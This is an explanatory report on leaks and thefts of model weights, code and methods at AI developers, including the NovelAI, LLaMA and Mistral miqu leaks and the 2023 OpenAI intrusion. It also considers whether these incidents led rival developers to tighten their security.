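# Leaks and thefts at AI developers, and whether rivals tightened security afterward

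## What AI developers can lose, and what would count as a response

AI developers are companies that train artificial intelligence models. Those that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are called frontier developers. These companies depend on confidential material: trained models, the software around them, research methods and hardware designs. Since 2022 AI developers have lost such material to partners, intruders, employees and compromised suppliers.

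Most of these episodes are leaks or thefts. In a leak, protected material reaches outsiders through a mistake or through someone who had permission to see it. In a theft, an intruder or an insider takes it deliberately. An insider is an employee or contractor with legitimate access to the company's systems. Some losses start at another firm, as in a supply-chain attack, where the attacker reaches a company through software or services that the company gets from others.

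It is hard to establish whether an incident at one developer has led the others to tighten security, as one might expect. Companies keep most of their security measures secret, and they had several other reasons to improve them over the same years, including more dangerous models, new laws and fear of Chinese competitors.

### Four things worth stealing

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training. A model has a fixed structure, called its architecture, which is filled with billions of these numbers, and anyone with a copy of them can run and alter the model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the American research organisation RAND (2024), cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids that expense but still has to pay for computers to run the model, a cost RAND put at less than half a cent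 per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The thief also has to know the architecture, which the structure of the weights may reveal. A company that hosts its own model can monitor what customers ask, refuse some requests and close accounts, but it can't do any of this with a copy running on someone else's machines.

Source code is the software that trains, tests and serves the models. A thief who has the code but not the weights still needs someone to pay for training to get a working model. But the code shows the developer's methods, and an intruder can search it for flaws to use in a second attack.

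Training methods and data are a looser category that includes design documents and much internal discussion. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), cites an estimate that between 2012 and 2023 better methods halved the computing needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. According to the report, stolen weights give the thief one model that is ready to use, while a stolen method can improve every model the thief later trains, provided the thief has the computing power, data and engineers to apply it. Its example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Anyone who had obtained this method before publication would have had no model to deploy, but could have made each later model much more usable.

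Methods are also small enough for an engineer to remember after leaving, or to reveal in casual conversation. Training data is bulkier and often less exclusive, because developers scrape much of it from public sources or buy it from commercial suppliers. The recipe for cleaning and mixing the data may be worth more than the data itself.

AI developers can lose the designs of their chips and data centres. Frontier models run on very large numbers of linked, specialised chips, and some developers design their own. A competitor with the designs could save years of trial and error, though it would still need a factory able to make the chips. The documents may also describe a data centre's security, which could help someone planning a break-in.

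Distillation, a separate problem, means training one model on the outputs of another, which copies abilities without taking the weights. Developers do this legitimately, for instance to make small, cheap versions of their own large models. A competitor can also distill a developer's model by opening customer accounts, sending enormous numbers of questions and saving the answers. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported that the White House made this accusation about distillation in April 2026, and that OpenAI and Anthropic had earlier made similar complaints about DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. Three US agencies, the NSA, the FBI and CISA, issued a joint warning about such campaigns on 8 September, according to Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns*.

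Distillation and theft require different defenses. A developer counters distillation by limiting queries and closing suspicious accounts, but neither step would hinder an employee copying a file.

### Why copied weights cannot be recalled

The largest version of Meta's LLaMA has 65 billion parameters. At 2 bytes per parameter, its weights fill 130 gigabytes, which a connection of 1 gigabit per second can transfer in a little over 17 minutes. RAND notes that models still perform decently with only 4 bits per weight, which would shrink the file to 32.5 gigabytes and the transfer time to less than four and a half minutes. RAND put the frontier models of 2024 at a terabyte or more, and a terabyte takes about two and a quarter hours on the same connection.

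A developer can't disable stolen weights the way a company can disable a stolen password. The file runs without any connection to the developer, every copy works as well as the first, and a court order to delete it reaches only the holders whom the court can identify. RAND counted at least one case by early 2024, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly. It cites LLaMA and a model from the French company Mistral. Anything a developer does after such a loss can protect its next model but can't recover the lost one.

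### RAND's five security levels

RAND's 2024 report is the closest thing the field has to a common measure of security. RAND interviewed 32 experts, including senior security staff at frontier developers, and listed 38 ways to get at model weights, from unpatched software and bribery to armed break-in. It sorted attackers into five classes by resources and defined a security level (SL) to match each class.

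| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough size of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person with some training, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with far less money but real access |
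| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state services | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, plus state resources |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion, plus access built over decades |

The levels are cumulative, and each has a list of measures. SL2 is mostly ordinary good practice done thoroughly. SL3 is the first level to cover insiders, and three of the controls listed there recur in developers' later announcements and promises.

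One is a limit on outgoing data. Researchers can send code and data freely to the server that holds the weights, but results come back only at a capped rate. RAND's example is 400 kilobytes per hour. At that rate, copying out the 130-gigabyte file from the calculation above would take about 37 years, and a one-terabyte model about 285. RAND warns that the method could stop working if much smaller models became dangerous. At SL4, the limit must be built into hardware so that an intruder who controls the software cannot remove it.

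Another safeguard is two-person approval. At least two people must approve any change to sensitive code, and several people, including a senior executive, must consent before anyone makes a full copy of the weights. This is meant to stop both a lone disgruntled employee and an outsider who has stolen one employee's login.

The third is giving fewer people access to the weights. At SL2, the whole relevant development team may work with them. At SL3, RAND suggests that no more than 100 people be able to run their own code against the weights under an output limit, no more than 50 be able to work with them directly on an isolated network, and no more than 20 be able to make copies.

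The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Their opinions ranged from the view that SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker to the view that no system could seriously obstruct a top state. Some insisted that the number of people with access had to fall to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. RAND also describes a heated debate over output limits. It says its lists are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, so a developer that says it has reached SL3 is reporting an uncertified judgement. In 2024, RAND concluded that nobody could yet achieve SL5.

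Later work by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extends the scale. It keeps the five classes of attacker, renames the original levels "weight security levels" and adds five "insight security levels" for methods. A developer might reasonably aim for level 4 on its weights and level 2 on its methods. The main tool for protecting methods is compartmentalisation, which means splitting knowledge up so that few people or machines hold all of it. This quickly becomes burdensome, and at the top of the scale the measures include bans on remote work, travel restrictions and even living quarters on site.

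*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft from the SL5 Task Force, sets out detailed requirements for the highest level. The task force is a non-profit group that includes security engineers from frontier developers. Under the draft, developers would keep model weights in enclaves inside a network with no outside connections and a physical limit on outgoing bandwidth, and would move anything larger on encrypted storage devices. The draft also covers research and software that would help an adversary build a comparable model, inputs that someone could poison, and outputs that someone could use for distillation. The group wants developers to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to.

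Cost is an obstacle to reaching SL5. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, argues that each further layer of protection costs a company much more than the last, while the benefit goes mostly to society at large. If that is right, a company may not pay for SL5 on its own, even after a frightening theft at a competitor.

### Three responses and five questions

Security can change in three ways after an incident. The victim can repair its own defences, as nearly any company would. A rival can change its defences because of what happened to the victim (a rival response). Or common rules can change through a law, a government standard or a joint commitment, which also affects companies that never had an incident. Only the last two would show that a loss at one developer made others more secure.

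Frontier developers announce security measures often, and incidents are frequent enough that one will precede almost any announcement, so it is easy to mistake a coincidence for a rival's response. Five questions help to distinguish the two, and they apply equally to a victim's repairs and to new rules.

1. Did the change come after the incident? The date of the decision matters more than the date of the announcement. Some of RAND's higher-level measures take years to put in place, so a company may unveil in June what it ordered two winters earlier.
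2. Did the company give the incident as its reason? A clear statement is good evidence, though imperfect. A company may present a planned upgrade as a swift reaction, or keep quiet about a rival's breach because mentioning it would suggest that its own systems had the same hole.
3. Does the change close the route that the attacker or the leaked material took? RAND stresses that strength against one kind of attack does not make up for weakness against another. More guards at a data centre do nothing about a contractor with a valid password.
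4. Could something else explain it? The most common alternative lies in the developers' safety frameworks, the published policies that say which safeguards a company will apply as its models grow more dangerous. Under such a policy, a new model that crosses a danger threshold calls for tighter security whether or not anyone has stolen anything. New laws and worry about foreign competitors can have the same effect.
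5. Did the company carry it out, or only promise it?

Suppose an employee of one developer uploads design documents to a personal cloud account. Three months later a rival blocks such uploads, tells its staff that the case prompted the change, and an outside auditor confirms that the block works. That would be about as strong as evidence of a response gets. If the rival instead published a plan for better-guarded data centres in the week it released a much more capable model, very little besides the timing would suggest that the plan was a response to the leak. Most real cases fall between these two, and there is usually no way to tell whether the incident prompted the change.

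### Why outsiders see so little

Some of the secrecy is sensible, because a company that described its defences in detail would help the next attacker. Under RAND's SL4 list, developers should treat the details of how they protect weights as sensitive. As a result, outsiders cannot check most claims. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker gave a personal estimate of where developers stood on RAND's scale, after remarking that the information was "not publicly stated anywhere". Outside ratings have reached the public mainly through the press. In December 2026, the Financial Times placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026).

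The incidents themselves are hidden too. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Most intrusions by advanced, persistent groups go undiscovered for years, so a victim may not know it was attacked. Even if it knows, it may have no legal duty to tell anyone, and it may worry about how investors and customers would react.

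Secrecy skews the known cases. Files that anyone can download are noticed at once, and prosecutions produce court papers, but a quiet copy made by a foreign intelligence service leaves no such public evidence. The attackers that SL4 and SL5 are meant to stop are therefore the least likely to appear among the public examples. Secrecy can also hide how rivals respond. A rival could withdraw access from two hundred people within days of reading about a breach and never mention it, so the lack of a visible response is weak evidence that nobody responded.

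## Model weights that reached the public: NovelAI, LLaMA and Mistral

Three sets of privately held model weights became available for anyone to download between October 2022 and January 2024. An intruder stole the first from NovelAI, a small image and story generator. The other two leaked after Meta and Mistral gave copies to people outside their companies.

### NovelAI, October 2022

NovelAI is a subscription service that generates stories and pictures. Its developer, Anlatan, made the image models by training Stable Diffusion further on a large collection of anime-style pictures. Stable Diffusion's weights were already public, so Anlatan's secrets were the results of its own training and its own code.

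NovelAI's image generator opened on 3 October 2022. Three days later, NovelAI announced on Twitter that someone had hacked Anlatan's repository on the code-hosting site GitHub and source code had leaked. Wikipedia's *NovelAI* cites the Japanese site Gigazine for this. It also cites ASCII.jp, which dated the leak to 8 October, judged the code probably genuine and noted that nobody had disclosed how the intruder got in.

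The announcement mentioned only code, but at least one model had also leaked. In a copyright notice to GitHub on 30 November, Anlatan (2022) complained that a user was distributing "our model and development code" for the second time. The user's page linked to downloads of the leaked software and contained a copy of part of Anlatan's server code. Anlatan asked GitHub to remove the page and 23 copies that other users had made of it.

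Anlatan did not explain in the notice how the model had left the company. GitHub blocks ordinary files larger than 100 megabytes, and an image model of this kind takes up gigabytes, so the intruder may have found it on another server, perhaps using passwords left in the code, though this is a guess.

Within days of the theft, the company published some of its methods in a blog post, *NovelAI Improvements on Stable Diffusion*. It described sorting training pictures into groups by shape, so that the model could learn from nearly whole pictures instead of square crops that cut off heads and feet. The company had also tripled the maximum prompt length, from 75 tokens to 225. The post doesn't mention the breach, which may have had little to do with its timing. Emad Mostaque, then head of Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, said that month that NovelAI had been about to publish its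 improvements anyway, probably the following week (Drennan, *Q&A with Emad Mostaque*, an edited transcript). NovelAI kept its weights private for longer, releasing its oldest anime model, *nai-anime-v1-full*, in August 2024.

In the same session, Mostaque said that Stability had a strict policy of not supporting stolen code, and that he had approved a ban on a programmer known as Automatic, who had written a popular interface for Stable Diffusion. The ban applied only to Stability's own chat server, and the company left Automatic's code on GitHub alone. Stability's response dealt with users' behaviour and did nothing to make its own files harder to steal.

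In the same answer, Mostaque mentioned that Stability's own model weights had already leaked after the company released them to academics. Five months later, Meta's LLaMA leaked in the same way.

### LLaMA, March 2023

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models, on 24 February 2023. Researchers could apply for the weights through an online form, and Meta approved them case by case, CyberScoop reported. Each approved applicant received a private download link. Researchers who used it had a complete copy on computers Meta did not control, so any one of them could make the model public, carelessly or deliberately.

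About a week later, on 3 March, someone posted a torrent of LLaMA on the message board 4chan, according to The Verge's *Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online*. People who download a torrent can also pass pieces of the file to others, so the owner has no central server to shut down. Tech Newsday's *Meta’s LLaMA leaks* dated the post to the previous evening and named the user as "llamanon". Matthew Di Ferrante, an engineer with access to the official version, compared it with the leaked one for The Verge and found that they matched.

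Whoever made the torrent had left a private Meta link inside it. Shawn Presser, an independent researcher (username shawwn), noticed that the link still worked and was much faster than the torrent. Presser wrote a script, *llama-dl*, to use the link. According to the script's notes, downloading all four models (235 gigabytes) took 98 minutes. Meta shut the link off a couple of hours after the script appeared. Presser then put the files on another server and changed the script to fetch them from there.

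Since every researcher got a different link, Meta could presumably tell whose copy had leaked. It refused to answer The Verge's questions about the leak's origin.

Someone also opened a pull request, or proposed change, to add the torrent link to Meta's own GitHub page for LLaMA, beside the form researchers used to apply for access. Tech Newsday reported that the pull request was titled "save bandwidth by using a torrent to distribute more efficiently". Anyone can propose such a change and the page's owner decides whether to accept it, so this was a prank and not a second breach. A second pull request offered a torrent with a different set of weights.

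Meta's public response was mild. Joelle Pineau, who ran its AI research division, said that some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process". According to a Vice report quoted in Slashdot's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, Meta did not deny the leak and stood by its practice of sharing models with researchers.

Meanwhile, Meta's representatives were trying to get copies removed. *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reported takedown requests for copies on GitHub and on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models. On 20 March, Meta asked GitHub, through the contractor OpSec Online, to remove Presser's script (Meta, 2023). GitHub applied the request to 403 repositories, nearly all of them copies of Presser's.

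The repositories in that request offered a way to download the weights, but taking them down did not remove the torrent. The request's legal basis was also uncertain, because no court had settled whether copyright covers model weights, which are numbers a computer produces in training.

At first it seemed that hardware might limit the leak's effects. Stella Biderman, director of the non-profit lab EleutherAI, told The Verge that most people didn't own machines able to run the largest version. But by 5 March Presser was quoting someone who ran it on a single rented data-centre chip for $1.50 an hour, after cutting the storage for each weight from 16 bits to 8. On 11 March, *Large language models are having their Stable Diffusion moment* (Willison, 2023) described LLaMA as a demonstration that language models could run on consumer hardware. The next day a programmer got LLaMA working on a Raspberry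 Pi, a cheap computer about the size of a bank card.

Observers disagreed about the danger. The security researcher Jeffrey Ladish predicted a wave of personalised spam and phishing. The researchers Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan responded to such warnings by saying that there seemed to be no documented cases of malicious use of language models. Biderman worried that if people broke the terms on which a company shared a model, companies would lose trust and share less.

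### Meta's next model

In June 2023, US senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, about the leak, a word they put in quotation marks. They said the full model had appeared online "regrettably, but predictably". They argued that Meta had given the files out with so little protection that it should have known they would spread, and that it appeared to have made no meaningful assessment of the risk beforehand.

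They acknowledged that open models help researchers find flaws and keep a few large companies from dominating the field. But they objected that a company can update and control a model on its own servers, whereas LLaMA would always be available to criminals. In their example, ChatGPT refused to write a note in which the writer pretends to be someone's son and asks for money, but LLaMA wrote it.

On security, the senators asked how many researchers had received the weights, how Meta had vetted them, what technical safeguards it had used against further copying, and whether it had sent takedown notices. They also asked whether Meta had considered letting researchers use the model through an API, which sends users' questions to a model on the company's servers, or inside a restricted environment of Meta's own. Either would have let people study LLaMA without holding a copy. The senators wanted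 answers by 15 June. Meta does not appear to have published a reply.

Meta released its next model, Llama 2, more openly on 18 July 2023, six weeks after the letter. Almost anyone could now get the weights, and the *Llama 2 Community License Agreement* (2023) set terms for using, modifying and redistributing the model. Biderman had feared that leaks would make companies share less, but Meta did not do so, at least in the short run.

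Meta was already arguing about openness before LLaMA leaked, according to The New York Times (2023). Scientists in Paris under Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, had built a model called Genesis and wanted to release it openly, but the legal and policy teams objected. In early 2023, executives fought over caution and speed as they considered how to answer ChatGPT. Competition with OpenAI gave Meta a reason to open its models even without the leak, though the leak may have helped LeCun's side by showing that a restricted release did little to limit access.

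In a July 2024 open letter accompanying the release of Llama 3.1, Zuckerberg argued that closing models would not keep them from hostile states. He wrote that those states are good at espionage, that a model fits on a thumb drive, and that most technology companies are far from being able to prevent such a theft. He concluded that keeping weights closed would mostly deny them to people who don't steal, such as those at small firms and universities.

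The point about size is right. The largest version of Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters, which take up 810 gigabytes at 16 bits each and would fit on a one-terabyte thumb drive sold in shops. Getting the file onto the drive is harder, since limits on outgoing data and on who may copy weights are meant to prevent that. Still, RAND had concluded earlier the same year that no developer could yet withstand a top-priority operation by a leading state, so Zuckerberg was not alone in his view of the strongest attackers.

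Zuckerberg's argument is much weaker for attackers less capable than a foreign intelligence service. A company that couldn't keep out such a service might well stop a criminal gang or an angry employee, and an open release gives the weights to both. How much that matters depends on what the model can do, and in 2024 many researchers thought the available models could do little harm. Zuckerberg also had a business interest in his conclusion, because Meta earned its money from advertising and would lose less revenue by giving models away than a company that depended on selling access to them.

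Meta has since moved away from this position. In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that more powerful AI would raise new safety concerns and that the company would have to be careful about what it released openly. By 2026 Meta had turned toward closed models, so it again has weights to protect. The LLaMA leak was more than two years old by then and is unlikely to have caused the change.

### Mistral's "miqu", January 2024

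On 28 January 2024 a user called "Miqu Dev" uploaded a 70-billion-parameter language model named miqu-1-70b to Hugging Face. The same day an anonymous user, perhaps the same person, posted a link on 4chan. VentureBeat reported that the model's instructions for formatting prompts matched Mistral's, and people began to guess that "miqu" stood for "Mistral quantized". Mistral often published models without explanation, so some suspected that the company had planted this one. The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reports that miqu-1-70b matched or beat Mixtral, Mistral's best openly released model, in most early tests, and that in one benchmark only GPT-4 scored higher.

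Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, explained the leak in a post on 31 January, which TechBriefly (2024) reproduced. He blamed "an over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers". The leaked model was an old one that Mistral had distributed "quite openly". Mistral had retrained it from Llama 2 as soon as it got access to its full computing cluster, to start work quickly with a few chosen customers. Meta had released Llama 2 deliberately, after the original LLaMA leaked.

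Mensch also called the leaked version quantised and watermarked. Both words matter for how easily weights escape and what a developer can do afterwards.

Quantising means storing each weight less precisely to shrink the file. At 16 bits per weight, a 70-billion-parameter model takes up 140 gigabytes. At 5 bits it takes up 70 billion × 5 ÷ 8 bytes, or about 44 gigabytes, plus a little extra for bookkeeping. A typical method divides the weights into small blocks and records the range of values in each. Five bits can represent 32 values, so the method divides the range into 32 evenly spaced steps and stores the number of the step nearest each weight. If the weights in a block run from −0.31 to 0.31, the steps are 0.02 apart, and a weight of 0.137 is restored as 0.13. Models still work surprisingly well with many such small errors.

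The smaller file is easier to run on a customer's own equipment, which gives the developer a good commercial reason to distribute it. It is also easier to leak, since it takes less than a third as long to transfer as the full-size model. Quantising protects the developer slightly, because the lost precision can't be recovered and the compressed format is awkward to train further. But within days another user had converted miqu back to an ordinary format. Maxime Labonne, a machine-learning scientist at JPMorgan Chase, called the result good and expected people to start improving on it.

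A watermark is a hidden mark that identifies a model. The developer might shift many of the weights by tiny amounts in a secret pattern, or train the model to give a peculiar answer to a secret question. If each customer's copy has a different mark, the developer can tell whose copy leaked. The developer can also use a watermark to show that a model circulating under another name is its own. Mensch attributed the miqu leak to a customer's employee within three days. A watermark may have helped, though he did not explain how Mistral knew.

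A watermark cannot stop anyone from copying or running the file, or show the developer where the copies have gone. Further training may weaken it, and coarse rounding can erase a pattern of very small changes. Two customers could also look for it by comparing their copies. Its main use is deterrence, since a person who expects to be caught may decide not to leak. LLaMA's unique download links should have had the same effect, but they didn't prevent that leak either.

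Unlike Meta and Anlatan, Mistral seems not to have tried to get the weights removed, and The Decoder's impression was that it had no plans to. Mensch commented on the Hugging Face page, suggesting that the uploader "might consider attribution". In *Ethical issue(s)*, a discussion thread on Hugging Face, users argued over whether to report the upload, and one said that Mistral seemed "to not care". Mistral had less reason to take legal action than a company whose income depended on that model. It published other models openly, had newer ones on the way, and got excellent publicity from the leak.

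### Whether the leaks taught rivals anything

LLaMA and miqu leaked because their developers had given complete copies to outsiders. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did not share their best models with outside researchers in this way. According to the Vice report, at the time of the LLaMA leak OpenAI, Google and Microsoft let people use their newest models only through consumer products or an API. They therefore had no such sharing to end after the leak. If either leak affected them, it probably confirmed a policy they already had for commercial as well as safety reasons.

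OpenAI and Anthropic also relied on partners to keep their weights safe, since OpenAI's models ran in Microsoft's data centres and Anthropic's on machines belonging to Amazon and Google. But a contract with a cloud company, which guards its own secrets in the same buildings, is very different from sending files to a list of approved academics, so any lesson from the LLaMA leak about vetting researchers would have been of little use to them.

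Outsiders can also gain access to a hosted model, but the developer can cut them off by finding and closing the account they use, which nobody could do once LLaMA's weights were public. In April 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic was investigating a claim of unauthorised access to Claude Mythos Preview through a vendor's systems. Anthropic had restricted the model to about 40 companies.

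Developers that gave out weights had the most to learn from earlier leaks, but the sequence of leaks suggests that they learned little. Stability's weights leaked after an academic release in 2022. Meta then chose an academic release for LLaMA, which leaked in March 2023. Ten months later, a model that Mistral had given to early customers leaked. Mistral's founders almost certainly knew about the LLaMA leak, since two of the three, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, had helped to create LLaMA at Meta. Mistral did watermark the file as a precaution against leaks, but Mensch gave no sign that LLaMA had prompted it.

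Each of these companies also published weights on purpose, and may have regarded a leak as an early, untidy release. A developer that expects to give a model away soon has little reason to spend money guarding it, so the companies weren't necessarily careless. On this reading, the leaks didn't lead to tighter security because they did the companies too little harm.

NovelAI's case is different, and in one respect more relevant to the frontier developers, because they also keep valuable code in online repositories. An intruder could in principle break into these, as one did at Anlatan. But Anlatan was a small company selling anime pictures, and without a public account of how the intruder got in, other firms had no particular weakness to check for. OpenAI or Google could have learned only that they should guard their repositories, which any security team would already have told them. That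 advice was still needed years later, in May 2026, when hackers took source code from Mistral, according to OECD's *Mistral AI Source Code Stolen in Major Data Breach* (2026).

### The case that the leaks mattered to policy

Some of the leaks' influence on rivals may have come through governments rather than directly. On this view, the LLaMA leak turned the loss of model weights from a specialist concern into a political issue, and politicians then pressed all the large developers to protect their weights.

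The best evidence is the senators' letter, in which two influential members of Congress, one from each party, responded to a specific leak within about three months and asked the company what safeguards it had used and what it would change. About six weeks later, in July 2023, leading developers promised the White House, among other things, to protect the weights of unreleased models. RAND's 2024 report, the most detailed guidance on securing weights, cited both LLaMA and a Mistral model.

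However, the letter supports a narrower claim than its timing suggests. Most of its questions concern Meta's decision to share the model, the tests it ran beforehand and how criminals might misuse the model. Two of the nine are about Meta's use of personal data. None specifically concerns a hacker or an employee stealing weights that the company meant to keep private. The remedy the senators had in mind was for Meta to keep its models on its own servers, as OpenAI did, which a developer could do without improving its defences against theft.

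Political concern about access to weights predates LLaMA. In the October 2022 session, Mostaque complained that Representative Anna Eshoo had asked for Stable Diffusion, which Stability had released deliberately, to be treated as a technology with both civilian and military uses. It is also hard to attribute the July 2023 promises to the LLaMA leak, because GPT-4 appeared less than two weeks after the torrent and alarmed many people who did not know about the leak. The case for the leak's influence would be much stronger if an official who negotiated the promises named LLaMA as a reason for the clause on weights.

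## The 2023 intrusion at OpenAI and the company's later security overhaul

Early in 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and read a forum where employees discussed the company's latest technology. The hacker took details of the technology's design but did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. OpenAI kept the theft secret for more than a year.

Over the next two years, the company greatly tightened its security. It announced some changes in 2024, and the Financial Times reported a broader clampdown in July 2025. People close to OpenAI linked that clampdown to DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that had released a strong model in January 2025 and that OpenAI accused of copying. The 2023 intrusion, the DeepSeek episode or several other events could have prompted the changes.

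### What the hacker read, and whom OpenAI told

The New York Times revealed the intrusion on 4 July 2024, citing two people familiar with it. The Star reprinted the article as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too*. OpenAI executives had told employees at an all-hands meeting in San Francisco in April 2023 and had also informed the board. They did not tell the public, the FBI or any other law enforcement agency.

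According to the two sources, one of the executives' reasons was that the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. The executives also believed that the hacker was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government, so they saw no threat to national security. OpenAI has not published the evidence for that belief. The FBI might have helped assess the threat, because it is hard to work out who is behind an intrusion and a private hacker can sell what he finds to a government.

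The hacker stole methods rather than weights, in the terms of RAND's later work. Engineers' conversations can be valuable to a competitor because they include failed experiments, which companies rarely publish and which the competitor would otherwise have to repeat. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, so people on the forum may well have discussed how the company made it, though this is a guess. Nobody has said publicly which threads the hacker read or how the hacker got in.

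After hearing the news, some employees worried that China or another adversary could steal the company's technology in the same way and questioned how seriously OpenAI treated security.

### Aschenbrenner's memo and dismissal

One of the worried employees was Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on preventing future AI systems from causing serious harm. He sent the board a memo arguing that OpenAI was doing too little to stop the Chinese government and other foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets. OpenAI fired him in the spring of 2024. Woo and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* that the company had also dismissed another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, and that it was unclear what information the two had supposedly leaked.

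Aschenbrenner gave his side on the Dwarkesh Podcast in June 2024. According to the blogger Zvi's summary in *OpenAI #8*, he said he had shared the memo with the board after a major security incident. He said OpenAI's human resources department then gave him an official warning and told him that worrying about Chinese espionage was racist and unconstructive. Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* also reported the warning.

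He said the alleged leak was a brainstorming document about the safety and security measures OpenAI would need in the future, which he had sent to three outside researchers for comment. He denied that it contained sensitive information. According to NDTV, he said the company had made it very explicit that the security memo was a major reason for firing him.

OpenAI disputes this. Its spokesperson, Liz Bourgeois, told The New York Times that the company appreciated the concerns he had raised and that they "did not lead to his separation". She also said OpenAI disagreed with many of his later claims about its work. Neither side has published the memo or the dismissal papers, so outsiders can't tell which account is right.

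He said in passing that the leadership was unhappy about the memo because, "apparently", the board had "hassled leadership about security". If so, the intrusion led to a memo that reached the directors, who then pressed the executives to improve security. This is the only public account of how the intrusion might have caused changes at OpenAI, but it is second-hand and comes from someone in dispute with the company.

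### What OpenAI announced in 2024

OpenAI made four security announcements in the nine weeks before the New York Times article. OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (3 May 2024) proposed six measures for protecting future systems. One was to keep model weights encrypted until they reach the chip that runs them and tie the decryption keys to particular chips, so someone who copied the file from a storage server could not use it. OpenAI also wanted to run its most sensitive work on systems separated from the internet, and it wanted data centres to have remote "kill switches" that could isolate a site or wipe its data. It presented these measures as goals that still required research and investment. Chips able to do the encryption were only just reaching the market.

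On 28 May 2024 the board formed a Safety and Security Committee and gave it 90 days to review the company's safeguards. Two former US cybersecurity officials, Rob Joyce and John Carlin, would advise it. OpenAI (2024) explained that it had recently begun training its next frontier model. Another obvious reason for the timing was that the co-founder Ilya Sutskever and the safety researcher Jan Leike had left earlier that month. Leike had accused OpenAI of neglecting safety in favour of "shiny products", as Fortune (2024) reported.

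OpenAI's post *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (5 June 2024) is the most informative of the four because it describes controls that the company said it was already using. The research systems had a "deny-by-default egress policy", which blocks every outgoing connection except those to destinations on an approved list. An intruder who gets onto a research server therefore can't simply send a file to their own computer.

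OpenAI required more than one person to approve access to the storage that holds model weights, and the permission expired after a set time. It had built a tool called AccessManager to handle such requests, which used GPT-4 to suggest the narrowest permission an employee needed for the job. An outside security firm had tested the research environment by trying to break into it.

Two of these controls resemble the SL3 measures on RAND's list, but RAND's cap limits how much data can leave, which a list of approved destinations does not do. An intruder who found a way to use an approved destination could still send a very large file there. OpenAI did not mention a cap, but it said it was withholding details of how it detects intruders, and it may have withheld other details too.

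On 13 June, Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the National Security Agency and US Cyber Command, joined the board and the new committee. In its announcement, OpenAI (2024) cited the growing importance of cybersecurity as AI's impact on the world grows.

OpenAI made all four announcements before the newspaper story, so they were not a response to public criticism of the intrusion. The company could have known that a story was coming, since reporters normally ask for comment before publishing. Aschenbrenner's podcast appeared on 4 June, the day before the post about research infrastructure, but the timing is almost certainly a coincidence, because the post has nine named contributors and describes systems that take months to build.

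OpenAI announced more changes after the story, in *An update on our safety & security practices* (16 September 2024). It accepted the committee's recommendations. The committee became an independent body of the board that could delay a model's release, and Sam Altman, the chief executive, was no longer on it. OpenAI also said it was pursuing "expanded internal information segmentation", which means dividing up what employees can see, and hiring more people to watch for attacks around the clock.

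Matt Knight, who had been head of security, became chief information security officer that same month. In October, Dane Stuckey joined from the data company Palantir to share the post, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Brings On Security Executive Dane Stuckey From Palantir* (2024). Stuckey's statement on joining, quoted in SecurityWeek's *Dane Stuckey Joins OpenAI as CISO*, was about protecting users and developing safe AI.

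OpenAI did not mention the intrusion in any of its posts about these changes, even after the public knew about it.

### How much the intrusion explains

The intrusion could have prompted the security measures, since OpenAI announced all of them after the April 2023 meeting. But the first announcement came more than a year after that meeting, and OpenAI has not said when it decided on any of the measures. Knight told The New York Times that OpenAI had begun investing in security years before it released ChatGPT in November 2022. If he is right, some of the measures the company described in June 2024 may predate the intrusion.

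Most of the controls also protect systems the hacker never reached. The May and June posts are largely about research supercomputers and model weights. Blocking outgoing connections from a training cluster does little to protect a discussion forum that staff read on their laptops.

The division of internal information that OpenAI announced in September 2024 fits the 2023 intrusion much better. A company forum is useful because many people can read it, but that also means one stolen login can expose a great deal. If employees could see only discussions about their own projects, an intruder using one employee's account would see only those discussions. A security team would probably recommend something like this whether or not it had studied the intrusion, since limiting access to what each person needs is standard advice.

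OpenAI had other reasons to act in 2024. In July 2023 it had promised the White House that it would protect unreleased weights, and in the May post it referred to those promises and to its safety framework. It was training a more capable model, and its safety staff had just criticised it in public. That year, US authorities also warned technology start-ups that China and other foreign adversaries were trying harder to get their sensitive data, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats*.

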